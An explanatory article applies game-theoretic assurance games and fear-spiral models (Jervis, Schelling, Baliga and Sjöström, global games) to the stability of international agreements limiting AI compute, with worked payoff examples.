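# When expecting a rival to cheat makes an agreement fail: assurance games and AI compute agreements

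## What is an assurance game, and how sure must each side be of the other?

An assurance game is a model in game theory of a joint project that every party wants to carry out but none wants to attempt alone. Scholars of international relations use it to explain why two states that would both prefer peace, or a limit on weapons, sometimes fail to achieve it. The same reasoning applies to any agreement that each side would honour if it could count on the other to do the same.

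Suppose two states have made a compute agreement, which limits the computing power they use to develop artificial intelligence (AI) by restricting or monitoring chips and data centres. Each would keep to the limit if it were sure the other was doing so, but each thinks the worst outcome is to hold back while the other races ahead. Neither can see into every data centre on the other's territory, so each must act on an estimate of how likely the other is to comply. If both estimates are low enough, both states will break an agreement that both wanted. The threshold depends on what each side stands to gain and lose, and simple algebra gives it once those stakes have numbers.

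### The four payoffs

Each side has two choices under the agreement. It can comply, which means keeping to the limits, or it can breach, which means advancing in violation of them. Two choices on each side make four possible outcomes, and a payoff is a number for how much a party values an outcome, with everything the party cares about already counted in. From the point of view of one state, the payoffs are:

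- C, if both states comply;
- T, if it breaches while its rival complies;
- P, if both breach and race;
- S, if it complies while its rival breaches.

Three of the letters are traditional in game theory and stand for temptation, punishment and the sucker's payoff.

A side's best response is the choice that gives it the best outcome, given what the other side does. Two choices form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither side would want to change its choice alone. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, calls the Nash equilibrium the basic solution concept of game theory.

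In an assurance game, C is larger than T and P is larger than S, so a state does best to comply if it expects its rival to comply, and to breach if it expects a breach. The game therefore has two equilibria in which each side is certain what the other will do, one where both comply and one where both breach. Both states prefer the first, but if both are breaching, neither gains by complying alone.

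The prisoner's dilemma, the better-known model of failed cooperation, differs only in that T is larger than C, so a state gains by breaching even when it is certain its rival will comply. Since P is also larger than S, breaching is best whatever the rival does, and mutual breach is the only equilibrium if the parties meet once. Reassurance therefore doesn't help. The parties need a way to make breaching less profitable, and until they find one, each is right to expect the other to breach.

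A government can prefer C to T out of self-interest alone. It might think that racing ahead of its rival without restraint would be dangerous to itself, or that a breach would bring down an arrangement worth more to it than a temporary lead. Jervis (1978) makes the second point in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that if the parties to a prisoner's dilemma expect to repeat it indefinitely, each has an interest in mutual restraint, and the situation becomes similar to an assurance game.

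### Rousseau's hunters and Jervis's states

The assurance game is also known as the stag hunt, after an example in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if all of them stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. The political scientist Jervis turned this story into a ranking of outcomes for states. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) describes his work on the subject as the seminal contribution. In his ranking, the best outcome is for everyone to cooperate and disarm (C), followed by staying armed while the others disarm (T), an arms competition with a high risk of war (P), and being disarmed while others are armed (S). His prisoner's dilemma has the same ranking except that T is above C.

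A hunter with these preferences does not want to leave his post, but he may fear that another hunter will. Jervis notes that the other hunter might not understand the situation, might be unable to resist chasing a rabbit, or might himself doubt someone else in the group. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse, because it gives the others grounds to think that the man who voiced it is about to leave.

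Jervis also found this ranking, with one outcome missing, in a British government memorandum. W. G. Nicholson wrote it in 1903 for the Committee of Imperial Defence, on whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. He considered three outcomes. If only Britain built (T), it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built (S), Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built (P), they would spend money and neither would be better off. He concluded in favour of building. He did not mention the possibility that neither would build (C), an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. Without C, the only listed result of not building was S, which looked worse than either result of building.

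States face problems that the hunters don't. A government cannot bind its successors, so a rival that is happy with an agreement today may be unhappy with it in ten years. States also seek resources and buffer territory abroad to protect what they already have. And many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe, which Jervis and others call the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size threatened any country with a coast. An outsider may therefore find it hard to tell whether a state is guarding against a breach of an agreement or preparing to commit one.

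### How much confidence compliance requires

Let p be the probability, in one state's judgement, that its rival will comply. If the state complies, it receives C with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff, meaning the average of the two weighted by their probabilities, is

pC + (1 − p)S.

If it breaches, its expected payoff is

pT + (1 − p)P.

Complying is worthwhile as long as the former is at least as large as the latter. Collecting the terms in p on one side and those in 1 − p on the other gives

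p(C − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S),

and solving for p gives

p ≥ (P − S) / ((C − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the required confidence, the lowest probability of the rival's compliance at which complying is worthwhile. It depends on only two quantities. P − S is what a state loses by complying when its rival breaches, compared with breaching too. C − T is what a state loses by breaching when its rival complies, compared with complying too. Complying is worthwhile when the odds that the rival will comply are at least P − S to C − T.

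Suppose C = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0. A state that complies when its rival breaches gets 4 less than if it had breached too, and a state that breaches when its rival complies gets 2 less than if it had complied. Complying is therefore worthwhile only if the odds that the rival will comply are at least two to one, a probability of 4/6, or about 67%. A state that thought its rival 60% likely to comply would expect 6 from complying (0.6 × 10) and 6.4 from breaching (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4). It would breach, even though it likes mutual compliance best and thinks its rival will probably comply. These payoffs are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, not estimates of what any government would gain or lose under a real compute agreement. The table changes the payoffs one at a time, except in the last row, where two change together.

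| Payoffs | Lost by trusting wrongly (P − S) | Lost by distrusting wrongly (C − T) | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 10, T = 8, P = 4, S = 0 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| T falls to 4 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| S falls to −12 | 16 | 2 | 89% |
| P falls to 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| C rises to 14 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| C rises to 100 and T to 98 | 4 | 2 | 67% |

When T falls to 4, breaching against a compliant rival brings no more than an open race would, and the state can reasonably comply even with a rival it thinks more likely to breach than not. When S falls to −12, being left behind is catastrophic, and 85% confidence that the rival will comply is no longer enough. Mutual compliance is worth 10 throughout, so the agreement itself has become neither better nor worse.

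The last row may be the least intuitive. Mutual compliance is worth ten times as much there as in the first row, but the required confidence is the same because the payoff from a breach against a compliant rival has risen by the same amount. Acharya and Ramsay (2013) reach the same result in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*. They write W for the value of mutual cooperation, b for what a country gives up by defecting against a cooperative rival, and w for what it loses by cooperating with a rival that defects. Their threshold is w/(w + b), which does not depend on W. For a compute agreement, this means that a benefit lowers the required confidence only to the extent that a violator would forfeit it. If restraint made the world safer for everybody, including a state that was secretly cheating, that safety would count towards T as well as C and would not make the agreement more stable.

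These results agree with Jervis's earlier argument, which he made without a formula. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when the payoff from mutual cooperation (C) or from being exploited (S) rises, or when the payoff from exploiting the other side (T) or from mutual defection (P) falls. (If P falls below S, mutual breach is worse than being exploited and the game is no longer an assurance game.) He said the same of anything that raises each side's expectation that the other will cooperate, which in the formula means a higher p.

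Of the four payoffs, Jervis gave S the most weight. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to take the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. States differ in the same way. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with a stable political system, could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions before acting. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor revealed itself. The confidence each country needed depended on its own payoffs, so Britain could accept more doubt than Austria could. People within one government can also disagree about S. Jervis reports that American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while the programme's advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe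 all but certain. The two sides could have disagreed about the programme even if they put the same probability on Soviet restraint.

Economists often divide the motives for breaking an agreement into fear and greed, and fear alone can be enough to cause a breach. In *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), Baliga and Sjöström give a player who acts aggressively a cost c. Aggression against a peaceful opponent also brings a gain µ, which measures greed, and a peaceful player who meets aggression suffers a loss d, which measures fear. Mutual peace is worth zero. A player has assurance preferences if c lies between µ and d, and the formula then gives a required confidence of (d − c)/(d − µ). If there is no greed, so that µ is zero, and d is ten times c, the required confidence is 90%. A state with these payoffs may therefore break an agreement with a rival it thinks 85% likely to comply, even though it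 would gain nothing by exploiting that rival.

As T approaches C, the loss from wrongly distrusting a rival shrinks towards zero and the confidence required to cooperate rises towards 100%. With C = 10, P = 4 and S = 0, a T of 9.9 already requires 98% confidence. Once T exceeds C, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no degree of confidence is enough. A state whose T is just below its C still has assurance preferences, but in practice it will behave much like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, since nobody is ever that sure of a rival.

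### When the rival may be a committed violator

The required confidence is one half of a comparison, and the other half is p, the confidence a state actually has. A state may doubt its rival because it suspects that the rival wants to cheat regardless, or because it suspects that the rival, though well disposed, is afraid of being cheated. The simplest model that contains both doubts is the one that Acemoglu and Wolitzky take as the starting point for their survey. (They call the choices dovish and hawkish; the version here restates it for an agreement.)

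Each state is one of two types. A willing complier has assurance payoffs, so it prefers to comply if its rival does. Acharya and Ramsay define a trustworthy state in the same way, as one whose best response to cooperation is to cooperate. A committed violator breaches regardless of what it expects its rival to do. Each state knows its own type but not its rival's, and begins with a prior h, the probability it gives to the rival being a committed violator before it sees new evidence. The two states' types are independent, each state knows the other's prior, and both choose at the same time.

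Suppose first that every willing complier intends to comply. The rival will then comply unless it is a committed violator, so p equals 1 − h. Compliance is the best response if

1 − h ≥ (P − S) / ((C − T) + (P − S)),

and if this holds for both states, compliance by all willing compliers is an equilibrium. Acemoglu and Wolitzky state the condition as a ceiling on mistrust. They set C to 1 and P to 0, which is harmless because only the proportions between the payoff differences matter, and they write g for T and l for the loss when S is −l. The ceiling on h is then (1 − g)/(1 − g + l), which is 1 minus the required confidence.

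With the payoffs 10, 8, 4 and 0, the ceiling on h is one third. At h = 20%, a willing complier expects 8 from complying and 7.2 from breaching, so the agreement can hold. At h = 40%, it expects 6 from complying and 6.4 from breaching, so the agreement cannot hold, even though each state thinks its rival is more likely than not to be willing. If 40% is also the true frequency of violators, then in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6) both states are willing to comply but breach anyway.

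Suppose instead that every willing complier intends to breach. The rival will then breach whatever its type, so p is zero, and because P is larger than S, the best response is to breach. This reasoning does not depend on h, so breakdown is an equilibrium whether violators are common, rare, or known by both states to be absent. A low h therefore makes compliance possible but does not guarantee it. When two willing compliers have no reason to expect one outcome over the other, the required confidence still matters, since a threshold above 50% makes breach what theorists call risk-dominant. But the condition on h does not determine which equilibrium they will reach.

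Both states must be sure enough of each other for an agreement to hold. Suppose state A is known to be a willing complier, but state B has a 40% chance of being a violator. State A is only 60% confident in state B, short of the 67% it needs, so it breaches. State B may also be a willing complier, and it has no doubt about state A's good intentions, but it breaches too because it can work out that state A will. Unequal payoffs can have the same effect. If h is 20% on both sides, a state that needs 67% confidence could comply, but if its rival has S = −12 and needs 89%, the rival will breach and the first state will have to do the same. Acemoglu and Wolitzky sum this up by saying that peace requires mutual trust. Even a trustworthy government that trusts its rival therefore cannot secure an agreement unless its rival also trusts it.

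These results depend heavily on the assumption that the states choose simultaneously and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also analyse a version in which one state moves first and the other responds. If the first mover's mistrust is low enough, breakdown is no longer an equilibrium in this version, because a state that visibly complies can count on a willing rival to do the same. A first mover that breaches meets a breach in return, so it gets P instead of T. With payoffs of 10, 8, 4 and 0, and a responder that reads the first move correctly, the first mover needs a confidence of 40% instead of 67%. Jervis similarly wrote that a state that can tolerate being cheated can wait and see what the other does. Two governments that cannot observe each other's data centres are closer to the simultaneous case, in which breakdown is always possible.

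In the model, mistrust is self-fulfilling when two willing compliers, states that would each comply if sure the other would, both breach because each expects the other to. If a state correctly expects a committed violator to breach, its mistrust is not self-fulfilling, because the violator would have breached anyway.

Baliga and Sjöström read Thucydides' account of the Peloponnesian War as describing an assurance game. In their account, neither Athens nor Sparta wanted the war, but each became convinced that it was coming and wanted to move first. Envoys from Corcyra persuaded Athens to side with them against Corinth, an ally of Sparta, and their decisive argument was that war with Sparta was inevitable. Corinthian envoys meanwhile reproached the Spartans for waiting to be invaded. The war they had all predicted then came. Baliga and Sjöström concede that such arguments about the origins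 of wars rest on subjective readings of history and that scholars will go on disagreeing about them. These disagreements are hard to settle because the historical record covers what each side did, but whether a war was an assurance game depends on what each side would have done if it had been sure of the other.

The parties themselves can't tell any better. In the breakdown equilibrium, willing compliers and committed violators both breach, so a breach doesn't show which type the rival is. A government that put the chance that its rival was a committed violator at 10% before a breach should still put it at 10% afterwards. Jervis's evidence suggests that governments do not always reason this way. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty, Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether any nation not planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Acheson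 agreed that none had, and said that a nation which thought the treaty was directed against it should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By their reasoning, a Soviet objection proved Soviet guilt. Neither man considered that a state with no aggressive plans might object out of fear.

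## How can a small fear of the rival break an agreement that both sides want?

When every state willing to comply needs the same confidence that its rival will comply, a small fear that the rival is a committed violator does no harm by itself. But each state also has to allow for its rival's fear of it. A series of arguments that began in nuclear strategy concerns whether these fears can reinforce each other until a very small doubt is enough to destroy an agreement.

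### Schelling's burglar

Schelling (1958) raised this question in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank. The analysis is also a chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). It opens with a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who is also armed. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the man wants to shoot, or because he thinks the man suspects him of wanting to, and so on. Schelling saw the same structure in two business partners who each suspect the other of planning to run off with the joint assets, and in two nuclear powers when striking first carries an advantage. Each side's temptation to strike might be too small to cause an attack by itself, but grow as each side allows for the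 other's suspicions.

Schelling wanted to know whether rational people could fall into this trap, and his first attempts to model it failed. He tried combining the probability that the other side wants to attack, the probability that it thinks I want to attack, the probability that it thinks I think it wants to attack, and so on. Nothing connected each probability to the next, so he had to guess each one separately.

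He then gave each side a known probability of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, an accident or a hidden preference for war. His payoffs were C = 1, T = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −0.5, which make the required confidence 50%. Suppose each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally. If the other side chooses restraint, a side expects 0.64 from restraint and 0.4 from attacking, so both choose restraint and the risk from each stays at 20%. If each side's chance is 80%, both choose to attack. If only one side's chance is 80%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks as well. Each side's probability of attacking therefore either stays at its starting value or rises to 100%, and the fear of being feared does not raise it gradually.

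Schelling got a growing spiral of fear only when he changed how the sides decide. If fright makes a man more likely to shoot, each man's fear increases the other's. A rational government with an imperfect warning system can behave in much the same way. To reduce the chance of mistaking an attacking plane for a seagull, it must accept a higher chance of mistaking a seagull for a plane. When it fears an attack more, it accepts more false alarms, and because a false alarm may lead it to attack, its rival then has more to fear. Schelling's remaining case was a committee that votes on whether to attack and whose members tolerate different amounts of risk. As the enemy becomes more likely to attack, more members vote to strike first, which gives the enemy more reason to attack.

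### A model in which states differ in their reluctance

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) shows how a spiral can arise among rational states if governments differ in the way Schelling's committee members do. In its model, two governments each decide, once and at the same time, whether to build new weapons, and neither knows how reluctant the other is. This section restates Baliga and Sjöström's simpler 2011 version in terms of an agreement.

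As in the earlier comparison of fear and greed, c is a state's cost of breaching the agreement, μ is its gain from exploiting a rival that complies, and d is its loss from being exploited. The cost includes money, moral or political reluctance, and the value of whatever else the government could have done with its resources. A leader who enjoys the prestige of a new weapon, or needs to please a constituency that wants one, has a low c.

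| | Rival complies | Rival breaches |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | C = 0 | S = −d |
| State breaches | T = μ − c | P = −c |

Both states know μ and d, and d is the larger, so being exploited hurts more than exploiting helps. Each state knows its own c. All it knows about its rival's is that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum M. A state's cost puts it in one of three groups:

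- A state with c below μ is a committed violator, because breaching pays even against a rival that complies.
- A state with c between μ and d is a willing complier.
- A state with c above d is an unconditional complier. Breaching would cost it more than being exploited would, so it complies whatever it expects.

Willing compliers now need different levels of confidence. The required level is still (d − c)/(d − μ), so a state whose cost c is just above μ needs close to 100% confidence, while one whose cost is just below d needs almost none.

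Let q be the probability that the rival will breach. A state that complies expects −qd, and one that breaches expects (1 − q)μ − c. Breaching is therefore better when

c < μ + q(d − μ).

A state breaches if its cost of breaching is below the right-hand side and complies if it is above. This cutoff rises with q, so the more breaches a state expects, the higher its own cost of breaching must be for it to keep complying.

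### The fear spiral, round by round

Suppose μ = 0.1, d = 1 and M = 0.9. All the payoffs here are assumptions. Committed violators have costs below 0.1, so they make up 0.1/0.9 of all possible rivals, or 11%. No state has a cost as high as 1, so there are no unconditional compliers, and the other 89% are willing compliers.

A state with a cost of 0.15 would comply if it were sure its rival would, since breaching would leave it 0.05 worse off. But there is an 11% chance that the rival is a committed violator, so the state can be at most 89% confident that the rival will comply, and it needs 94%. Even if every rival that isn't a committed violator complied, the state would expect −0.11 from complying and −0.06 from breaching, so it breaches. The same is true of every state with a cost between 0.1 and 0.2.

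A state with a cost of 0.25 needs 83% confidence, so it would comply if the risk of a breach were only 11%. But it can work out that states with costs between 0.1 and 0.2 will also breach, which raises the risk to 22% and leaves it at most 78% confident. It therefore breaches, as does every other state with a cost below 0.3. Each round adds a band of states 0.1 wide, which raises the chance of a breach by 11 percentage points and the cutoff by another 0.1. After eight rounds, the cutoff reaches 0.9 and every state breaches, including those that needed only about 12% confidence.

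| Rounds of fear | Cutoff if M = 0.9 | Share that breach | Cutoff if M = 1.5 | Share that breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (committed violators only) | 0.10 | 11% | 0.10 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 22% | 0.16 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.20 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 44% | 0.22 | 15% |
| 8 | 0.90 | 100% | 0.25 | 17% |

The rounds are steps in reasoning, and both states can go through all of them before either acts and without receiving any bad news. In this spiral both states understand their situation perfectly, and each is right to expect a breach, whereas Jervis had suggested that arms spirals happen partly because the parties don't understand them.

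Most states end up much worse off than they would have been under compliance. A state with a cost of 0.5 gets a payoff of −0.5. If every willing complier had complied, its expected payoff would have been −0.11, because it would have suffered only when it met a committed violator. In 79% of pairings (0.89 × 0.89), both states are willing compliers and could have kept the agreement if each had known the other's cost.

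When M is below d, making violators rarer slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. If μ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, only about 1% of possible rivals are committed violators, and the spiral takes 24 rounds instead of eight, but it still reaches every type. Compliance by every type is an equilibrium only when μ is exactly 0, meaning there are no violators.

### What stops the spiral

If M rises to 1.5 while μ and d stay the same, committed violators fall to 7% of possible rivals, 60% are willing compliers, and the remaining 33% have costs above 1 and comply unconditionally. The spiral starts as before, but each round adds only 60% as much to the cutoff as the previous one (0.06, then 0.036, then about 0.022), so the cutoff approaches a limit.

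At the limit, a state whose cost is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between complying and breaching. Call this cutoff x. If the rival uses the same cutoff, it breaches with probability x/M, so

x = μ + (x/M)(d − μ),

and solving for x gives

x = μM / (M − (d − μ)).

With these numbers, the cutoff is 0.15/0.6, or 0.25, and the share of states that breach is 0.25/1.5, or 17%. Fear of the rival has more than doubled the share that breach, from the 7% that would have done so anyway, but the other 83% comply.

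Unconditional compliers stop the spiral because every state knows that at least a third of its possible rivals will comply whatever they believe, so fear cannot reduce its confidence below that level. A willing complier that needs less confidence than that can always comply, which gives states that need slightly more a reason to comply as well.

Dividing the formula for x by M gives the share of states that breach, which equals the number of committed violators divided by the number of committed violators and unconditional compliers together. In the example there is one committed violator for every five unconditional compliers, so one state in six breaches. Willing compliers, whose behaviour depends on what they expect, split between breaching and complying in the same proportion as the other states. If M is 1.05, unconditional compliers are only 5% of states, but 67% of states breach, compared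 with 100% without them.

The result also depends on how much a state loses by being exploited. If d rises from 1 to 1.2 while M stays at 1.5, the share that breach goes from 17% to 25%, although the number of committed violators is unchanged. An agreement can therefore become less stable because its members are more afraid of being left behind, even if none of them has become greedier.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

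The model with two types had two equilibria whenever mistrust was low enough, but this one has a single equilibrium in both examples. The results differ because the willing compliers in the two-type model all need the same confidence to comply, so a small risk of meeting a violator deters either all of them or none. If it deters none, the spiral doesn't start, and compliance remains an equilibrium alongside breakdown.

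When costs vary continuously, some willing compliers have costs so close to μ that even a tiny risk of the rival breaching makes them breach too. Compliance by all willing compliers is therefore never an equilibrium. If there are unconditional compliers, breach by all willing compliers isn't one either, because a state with a cost just below d will comply if it sees any real chance that its rival will. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, describe this as a benign spiral that may counteract the vicious one. If M is again 1.5 and every willing complier intends to breach, the cutoff is 1. A rival then breaches with probability 67%, and the best response is a cutoff of 0.7. The next best responses are 0.52 and 0.41, and the series falls towards 0.25. The spiral of fear reached the same number from below, so there is no other equilibrium. With M = 0.9, there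 are no unconditional compliers to start the benign spiral, so breach by everyone is the only equilibrium.

The two spirals meet only if costs are spread out enough. Suppose 2% of states are committed violators and the other 98% have costs between 0.5 and 0.9, with μ = 0.1 and d = 1 as before. The most nervous willing complier needs to be 56% confident that its rival will comply, and it can be 98% confident if all the willing states comply. The spiral therefore never starts, and all 98% can comply. It is also an equilibrium for every state to breach, so this case has the same two possibilities as the model with two types.

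Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 paper gives a general test called the multiplier condition. Let F(c) be the share of states whose cost of breaching is below c. If F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost, even the smallest temptation to exploit a complying rival is enough to make everyone breach. F(c) × d is roughly what a state with cost c loses by complying if all states less reluctant than itself breach, and c is its cost of breaching. The uniform distribution with M = 0.9 passes the test. The distribution with a gap fails it at c = 0.5, where F(c) × d is only 0.02. Baliga and Sjöström note that in an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, which had only a few types of state, the fear did not spread if aggressive states were rare.

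How far a small fear spreads depends on how many governments are almost as willing to breach as the committed violators, and nobody can observe a government's reluctance to breach directly. This is probably the model's most important limitation as a guide to real agreements. The argument for assuming a wide range of reluctance is that a government that knows very little about its rival should not rule out much.

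### What happens when the assumptions change

Baliga and Sjöström assume that a state can't infer anything about its rival's cost from its own. They argue that prestige, domestic politics and competing priorities differ between countries and leaders. The assumption is less plausible when two states are competing for the same prize, such as the oil field of uncertain value in their 2009 paper. If one state finds the prize tempting, it has reason to think its rival does too. A compute agreement could be like this if both governments judged the value of a lead in AI from the same evidence. This similarity has an ambiguous effect on the spiral. States close to being committed violators become more afraid, because they think their rival is probably like them, and this speeds the spiral up. But each state also has a better idea of its rival's payoffs, and when little uncertainty is left, several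 equilibria may be possible again.

The spiral also needs doubt on both sides. Baliga and Sjöström show that the fear cannot spread in the same way if one state's cost is public. With μ = 0.1, d = 1 and M = 0.9, suppose everyone knows that state B has a cost of at least 0.2. State B can then tolerate an 11% risk that state A is a committed violator. Knowing this, state A can comply if it is a willing complier. Universal breach is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one. Making one state's intentions clear may be enough to save an agreement, as long as the remaining doubt about the other is small.

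The states in the basic model cannot communicate. Baliga and Sjöström find that talk can prevent nearly all breaches if committed violators are rare enough, while Acharya and Ramsay find that in many situations talk doesn't restore cooperation.

If μ is larger than d, a state that expects a breach instead becomes more inclined to comply, as in the game of chicken, and uncertainty can help keep the peace. Baliga and Sjöström also say that their 2004 results on the value of talk do not apply to decisions to go to war if striking first brings a large advantage, because the game is then closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

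The spiral also requires long chains of reasoning. In the example, a state with a cost of 0.85 breaches only because it expects its rival to follow the argument through many steps and to expect the same of it. If both governments stopped after two rounds, a third of states would breach instead of all of them, which is still three times the share of committed violators.

### When the states meet again and again

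Finally, the game is played only once, so a state that cheats never faces its rival's response. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard 2016), a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, repeats the game indefinitely, with two states deciding in each period whether to build a nuclear weapon. A state that cheats then also risks starting a race with a rival that would otherwise have done nothing.

Balsgaard analyses a strategy in which each state complies for as long as both have complied. After any breach, both breach in every later period, except for unconditional compliers, which always comply. He shows that this is an equilibrium if states care enough about the future, which here means that their discount factor, the weight they give a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now, is above one half.

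In this equilibrium no willing complier breaches in the first period, and some committed violators hold back too. For example, when μ = 0.1, d = 1 and M = 1.5, a state with a cost of 0.08 gains 0.02 per period from a breach as long as its rival doesn't respond, but loses 0.08 per period once the rival does. Two thirds of possible rivals will respond. Committed violators make up 7% of states, but with these payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, Balsgaard's formula implies that about 3% of states breach at the start, compared with 17% in the single game. With a discount factor of 0.6, between 5% and 6% breach at the start.

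Repeating the game also reverses the effect of having more states that comply unconditionally. In the single game these states reassure everyone else, but in the repeated game they also let violators breach without punishment. Suppose d falls from 1 to 0.75, so that half of all states comply unconditionally instead of a third. The share of states that breach falls from 17% to 12% in the single game, but rises from 2.9% to 4.0% in the repeated game with a discount factor of 0.9. Balsgaard concludes that a state that gives up nuclear weapons should make clear that it would reconsider if others acquired them.

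The thesis offers the model as an explanation of why so few states have built nuclear weapons. Forecasts in the 1960s put the number of nuclear powers at 15 to 25 by the end of the 1970s, but in 2015 there were nine. If states were playing a single game driven by fear of being left behind, one would expect the weapons to have spread much faster. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty, domestic politics or the psychology of leaders could also explain the low number, and the thesis does not test its explanation against these.

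Balsgaard proves that the cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that states will reach it. He also assumes that some states comply unconditionally, so the thesis doesn't cover cases like M = 0.9, where the single game ends in universal breach. The strategy also requires each state to see what its rival did in the previous period. If a state can hide a breach, its rival won't respond, and the fear of starting a race will do less to deter breaches. A compute agreement would face this problem if one side could train AI systems in data centres that the other didn't know about.

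## When compliance and breakdown are both stable, which one follows?

Compliance can be stable in both Balsgaard's repeated game and the model with two types of state, but neither shows that states will comply rather than let the agreement break down. Game theorists call the choice between such outcomes the problem of equilibrium selection. They have proposed rules for solving it, and experimenters have tested those rules by having people play assurance games for money.

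### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out two of these rules in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every party is better off in it. Because C is larger than P, mutual compliance always payoff-dominates mutual breach in an assurance game. If parties always chose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, they would always comply.

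Risk dominance depends on how badly each choice can turn out. In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant choice is the one that is best for a party that thinks its rival equally likely to comply or breach. Such a party expects (C + S)/2 from complying and (T + P)/2 from breaching, so complying is better if

C − T > P − S.

Compliance is risk-dominant when the required confidence is below one half. With the payoffs 10, 8, 4 and 0, if the rival is equally likely to comply or breach, complying yields 5 on average and breaching yields 6. Breach is therefore risk-dominant, even though mutual compliance yields more than twice as much as mutual breach. If T falls from 8 to 4, breaching yields an average of only 4 and compliance becomes risk-dominant.

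*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) uses two games to show why payoff dominance alone is hard to believe. In both, C is 1, T is −1 and P is 0. When S is −1, the required confidence is 33%, and most people would expect two sensible players to cooperate. When S is −100, the required confidence rises to 98%. Mutual cooperation is worth as much as before, but a player who sees more than about a 2% chance that the other will defect does better by defecting.

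When the two sides have different payoffs, Harsanyi and Selten's criterion makes mutual compliance risk-dominant if the product of the two sides' values of C − T exceeds the product of their values of P − S. This is equivalent to the two required confidences adding up to less than 100%. If one state needs 67% confidence, mutual compliance is therefore risk-dominant with a rival that needs 30%, but not with one that needs 40%.

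The weak point of risk dominance is its assumption that the rival is as likely to breach as to comply. Governments usually know something about each other, so it isn't obvious why they should reason as if they knew nothing.

### How small errors remove one of the outcomes

Carlsson and van Damme's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) studies global games, in which the parties don't know exactly which game they are playing because each sees the stakes with a small private error. It proves that in games with two parties and two choices, only the risk-dominant choice survives as the errors shrink towards zero.

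Suppose, again with assumed numbers, that mutual compliance is worth 10 to each state and complying alone is worth 0. Breaching is worth x whatever the rival does, so T and P both equal x and the required confidence is x/10. Regardless of the rival's choice, breaching is best if x is above 10 and complying is best if x is below 0. When x is between 0 and 10, the states are in an assurance game, and if both know x exactly, mutual compliance and mutual breach are both equilibria.

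Now suppose each state has only its own estimate of x, which is off by at most 0.1. Before making its estimate, each state thought a wide range of values about equally likely, so it thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be above its own as below it.

A state whose estimate is well above 10 will breach. A state whose estimate is exactly 10 has a 50% chance of facing a rival with a higher estimate, which will breach. Complying therefore brings it at most 5 on average, while breaching brings about 10, so it breaches too. A state with an estimate of 9.9 also breaches, because the chance that its rival's estimate is above 10 is still large enough to make complying the worse choice. If the errors are spread evenly, this reasoning applies to every estimate down to about 9.84.

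States can now work out that any rival with an estimate above 9.84 will breach. A state exactly at this new boundary again sees a 50% chance of a breach and expects at most 5 from complying, so it breaches, as do states just below it. The boundary keeps falling as long as breaching there yields more than 5.

The same reasoning applies from the other end. States with estimates below 0 comply, so a state on that boundary has at least a 50% chance of a compliant rival and expects at least 5 from complying. It therefore complies too, and the boundary rises until it also reaches 5. A state complies if its estimate is below 5 and breaches if it is above. An x of 5 means a required confidence of 50%, which is the risk-dominance threshold. A state on the boundary thus has good reason to hold the 50–50 belief that earlier looked arbitrary.

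Suppose a state estimates x at 6. It knows that x is between 5.9 and 6.1 and that both sides would get 10 from mutual compliance, but it still breaches. Its rival's estimate could be as high as 6.2, a rival with an estimate of 6.2 would think the first state's estimate could be as high as 6.4, and so on. After 20 such steps the chain reaches 10, where breaching is best whatever the other state does. Cutting the maximum error from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the chain 200 steps long, but the boundary between complying and breaching is still 5.

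This resembles the fear spiral, but the doubt has a different source. In the spiral, each state is unsure how reluctant its rival is to breach. Baliga and Sjöström note that their work, unlike the theory of global games, does not focus on cases where the two sides' information is highly correlated. In a global game, both sides look at the same stakes and see almost the same thing, and doubt can arise even if neither suspects the other of wanting to cheat.

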